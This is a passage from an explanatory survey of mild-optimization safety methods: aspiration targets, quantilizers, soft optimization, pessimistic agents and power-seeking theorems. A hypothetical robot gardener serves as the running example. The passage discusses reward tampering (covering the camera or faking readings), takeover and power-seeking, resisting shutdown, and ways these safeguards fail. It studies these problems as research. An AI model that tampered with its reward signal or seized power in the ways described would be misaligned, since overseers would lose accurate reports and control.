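Suppose the robot picks staying at home and walking. It then walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack if it does, so it gets 2.5 apples on average. If it takes the bus instead, it can average between 2 and 4 apples, and its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. At the market the range is 3 to 6, so its new target is a quarter of the way up, at 3.75. The robot meets this target by buying one pack three-quarters of the time and two packs otherwise. Since it reaches the market on two-thirds of trips, the average is again 2.5. The post proves that the method always hits the target on average if the robot's model of the world is correct and the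 target is attainable.

This guarantee doesn't restrict how the agent hits the target. The agent could toss a weighted coin once and then either maximize or minimize for the rest of the task. According to the post, an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Step-by-step targets allow moderate actions but don't always prevent maximizing. If the agent takes an action whose range ends below the current target, it has to maximize from then on to reach the top of that range.

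If the robot gardener has a target expected reward of 0.70, it could mulch on half of all mornings and water by hand on the rest. It could also put up the card on half and do nothing on the rest, or write "0.70" on the card and leave it there. All three plans average 0.70. The target removes one motive for a takeover, because the agent gains nothing by raising its expected reward above the target, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer honest work.

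The published algorithm avoids part of the problem by assuming that designers supply a correct model of the world, including the quantity to measure. If the model counts apples, falsifying the record of apples doesn't bring the robot closer to its target. The problem returns if the robot has to learn from a camera what to count.

### What secondary criteria add

The agent can pick its candidate actions by any method, so designers can choose a method that makes it safer. *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals* (Heitzig, 2024) adds criteria for picking the candidates and replaces the single target with a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once and suggests more criteria.

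One criterion is low variance, so that the agent gets close to its target every time and not just on average. In the garden, this favours the card that reads "0.70", because that reading never varies. Another criterion is closeness, measured by KL divergence, to a default policy such as one learned from people. This criterion would count against most interventions, but as a penalty it has the weaknesses of the penalties already described.

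The most relevant criterion for takeovers is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or if it malfunctioned. When the result of every action is predictable, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences the agent can still take. A robot with ten possible sequences scores 2.3. If it gains control of a building and then has a million possible sequences, its score rises to 13.8. The criterion therefore discourages takeovers that nobody foresaw, but putting a card on a camera would barely change the score.

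Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing such criteria, since that would be another form of extreme optimization. They suggest choosing actions at random, with worse-scoring actions less likely to be chosen. They argue that, as with quantilizers, a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be "special in a harmful way". But their agent doesn't have to sample from trusted behaviour, so the cap of 1/*q* doesn't apply.

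Their method can give a stronger guarantee against interventions that designers can name. The target can be a set of probabilities, for example at least a 90% chance that the plants get water and at most a 0.1% chance that the robot covers the camera. If the model is correct and the combination is possible, the agent achieves both. The 0.1% limit doesn't depend on how often people cover cameras. Unlike a quantilizer, though, the method requires the designers to think of each intervention in advance and the model to recognize it.

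### Letting the proxy's error set the limit

Soft optimization is often another name for mild optimization. Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* derives *q* from a limit on the proxy's average error. The agent has a model that assigns probabilities to the possible true values of each policy. Designers test the model on policies drawn from *D* and establish that its average loss is at most *B*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gives to the correct value, so a confident mistake has a high loss.

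Next, suppose the agent draws from another distribution that makes no policy more than 1/*q* times as likely as *D* does. Taylor's inequality then gives

average loss + *C* ≤ (*B* + *C*) / *q*,

where *C* is a constant that keeps the loss from being negative. The agent considers every assignment of true values that satisfies this limit, and picks the distribution of policies that does best under the worst of them.

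Even when the result isn't exactly a quantilizer, its largest probability ratio is 1/*q*, so the chance of an intervention is at most *p*/*q*. All the protection comes from that cap, because the average error can be small even when the errors on rare actions are huge. Suppose *B* is 0.1, *C* is zero and one draw in a million is an intervention. The model's loss on each intervention could be as high as 100,000 and the average could still be within 0.1. A value of *q* that suits ordinary errors may therefore be much too small for interventions.

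The limit is also useless for situations that never occur under *D*, where the agent must rely on its prior assumptions. Gillen hopes that uncertainty will carry over to new situations more easily than values do. A model could become less certain the further a situation is from its training data, and the agent would then avoid strange outcomes even if nobody had labelled them as bad. He also suggests penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected, since a quantilizer might otherwise build a maximizer. A commenter on the post mentioned unpublished work by Alex Appel on quantilizing agents that would preserve their own design.

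An agent with correct beliefs about its proxy's errors wouldn't need a cap. *AISC team report* (Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues, 2023), which came out of Gillen's work with a team at AI Safety Camp, shows that such an agent can maximize expected true value without being systematically disappointed. Problems arise when its beliefs about the errors are wrong.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, the true values of actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for 99% of actions and 10 for the other 1%. The agent can't tell the two kinds of action apart.

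| Proxy value | Expected true value | What an agent expects if it thinks all errors are small |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

An agent that knows about both kinds of error chooses an action with a proxy value near 3. An agent that thinks all errors are small chooses the action with the highest proxy value it can find, and gets almost nothing. Similarly, a robot gardener could maximize safely if it knew that readings of 1.00 usually come from cards, but designers can't supply accurate beliefs about interventions they haven't imagined. Fischer and colleagues doubt that it would help to add beliefs about how reliable those beliefs are, and turned to soft optimization to cope with the errors that remain.

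### Planning for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that guards against mistaken beliefs by assuming the worst. The agent has many models of the world, each weighted by how well it has predicted events so far. It selects models, starting with the highest-weighted, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and follows the plan with the highest score.

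An agent like this tends to avoid trying anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by credibility, and uses them to estimate the reward from acting as the mentor would. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by a randomly chosen margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero, the mentor chooses the action. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

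The main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as someone covering the camera. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

the agent never causes such an event for the first time, at any point in its life. Here *w* is the initial weight of the true model. The number *c* compares the initial weight of an altered copy of that model with *w*.

The altered copy matches the true world until someone covers the camera, and then predicts zero reward forever. Both predict the same observations until then, so their relative weights stay the same. If β is high enough, the altered copy is always among the credible models, so covering the camera has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or the mentor acts. The theorem about learned imitators uses altered copies to show that an imitator can't rule out tampering, whereas here they give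 the agent a reason to avoid it.

Designers don't have to foresee or describe the event. The proof also implies that one value of β covers every event simple enough for its *c* to be above a certain level. Suppose acting in a July snowfall is one of these events. The first time it snows in July, every action is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent lets a gardener act.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the altered copy has a thousandth of the true model's weight, and the true model starts with a weight of one half, β must be 99.9995% to limit the chance of failure to 1%. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. By the same reasoning, a 99.9995% pessimistic agent would exploit far fewer patterns.

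### How this differs from a probability bound

A quantilizer's bound applies to each draw, so the risk accumulates as the agent makes more draws. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but it applies only to the first occurrence of each event.

If the gardeners would never cover the camera, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cover it either, whereas a quantilizer that samples from a learned imitator might. But if a gardener has covered it even once, the guarantee no longer applies, and there is no limit on how often the agent may cover it. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time. This is good if the better action is honest work, but an intervention would also look better if the agent's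 models predicted a high reward for it. A quantilizer could increase the frequency of covering the camera by a factor of at most 1/*q*.

Cohen and Hutter also give an argument about reward tampering, which they stress isn't rigorous. The agent may find two models credible, one in which reward depends on what the camera records and one in which it depends on the operators' satisfaction. It judges tampering by the less favourable model, so it has no reason to run the experiment with the card. A gardener who put up a card as a prank could undermine the argument by running the experiment for the agent.

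The agent is idealized, like the cautious imitator that asks for help. Its models must include the true world, and the calculations are feasible only when the models are very simple. The results about reward and deferral describe only the long run, so designers can't use them to estimate how much of a mentor's time they will need.

### Random choice without human behaviour

Satisficers, quantilizers and some aspiration-based agents all rely on random choice. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show why randomness gives little protection unless designers base it on trusted behaviour. Many decision rules tend to favour options that keep more outcomes open, including satisficing, picking the best of several random draws, quantilizing from a uniform distribution, and even minimizing expected value.

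They introduce the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost catches him. If he turns right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. The table shows how often three agents survive, assuming the satisficer picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 and the quantilizer starts from equal probabilities. Each row covers two of the six orders.

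| Value of being caught | Maximizer | Satisficer | 0.5-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The maximizer and the quantilizer both favour survival in four of the six orders. The satisficer favours it in two and is never more likely to choose being caught. In general, if one option's outcomes contain *n* copies of another's, then for any set of values, at least *n* times as many ways of reassigning them among the outcomes favour the larger option as favour the smaller one. This result extends to any rule that depends only on the expected values of the available options. It doesn't cover agents that use a criterion such as disordering potential, which depends on more than expected values.

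Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this result and argues that most goals would lead a capable agent to avoid being switched off. A lasting takeover also keeps many outcomes open, although putting a card on a camera doesn't. The theorem only counts ways of assigning values, and real training doesn't pick goals by shuffling those values. Turner and Tadepalli say it doesn't prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world.

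Suppose a robot could bring about 10 outcomes while its operators are in control and another 9,990 only after a takeover. If *D* gives every outcome the same probability, *p* is 99.9% and the quantilizer's bound *p*/*q* is useless at any *q*. Even sampling directly from *D* would nearly always produce a takeover.

In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing movements at random to turning a steering wheel at random, as opposed to driving to a random destination. Random movements would rarely produce either a takeover or a well-kept garden. Kolb's proposal allows uniform base distributions in applications other than language models, which may be reasonable in a small game where no action can do much harm. Gillen would instead use a model that imitates people, partly because finding a useful plan in a uniform distribution would take so much optimization. Human gardeners are most likely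 to do ordinary work, even though they could bring about many other outcomes, and a uniform distribution doesn't reflect that preference.
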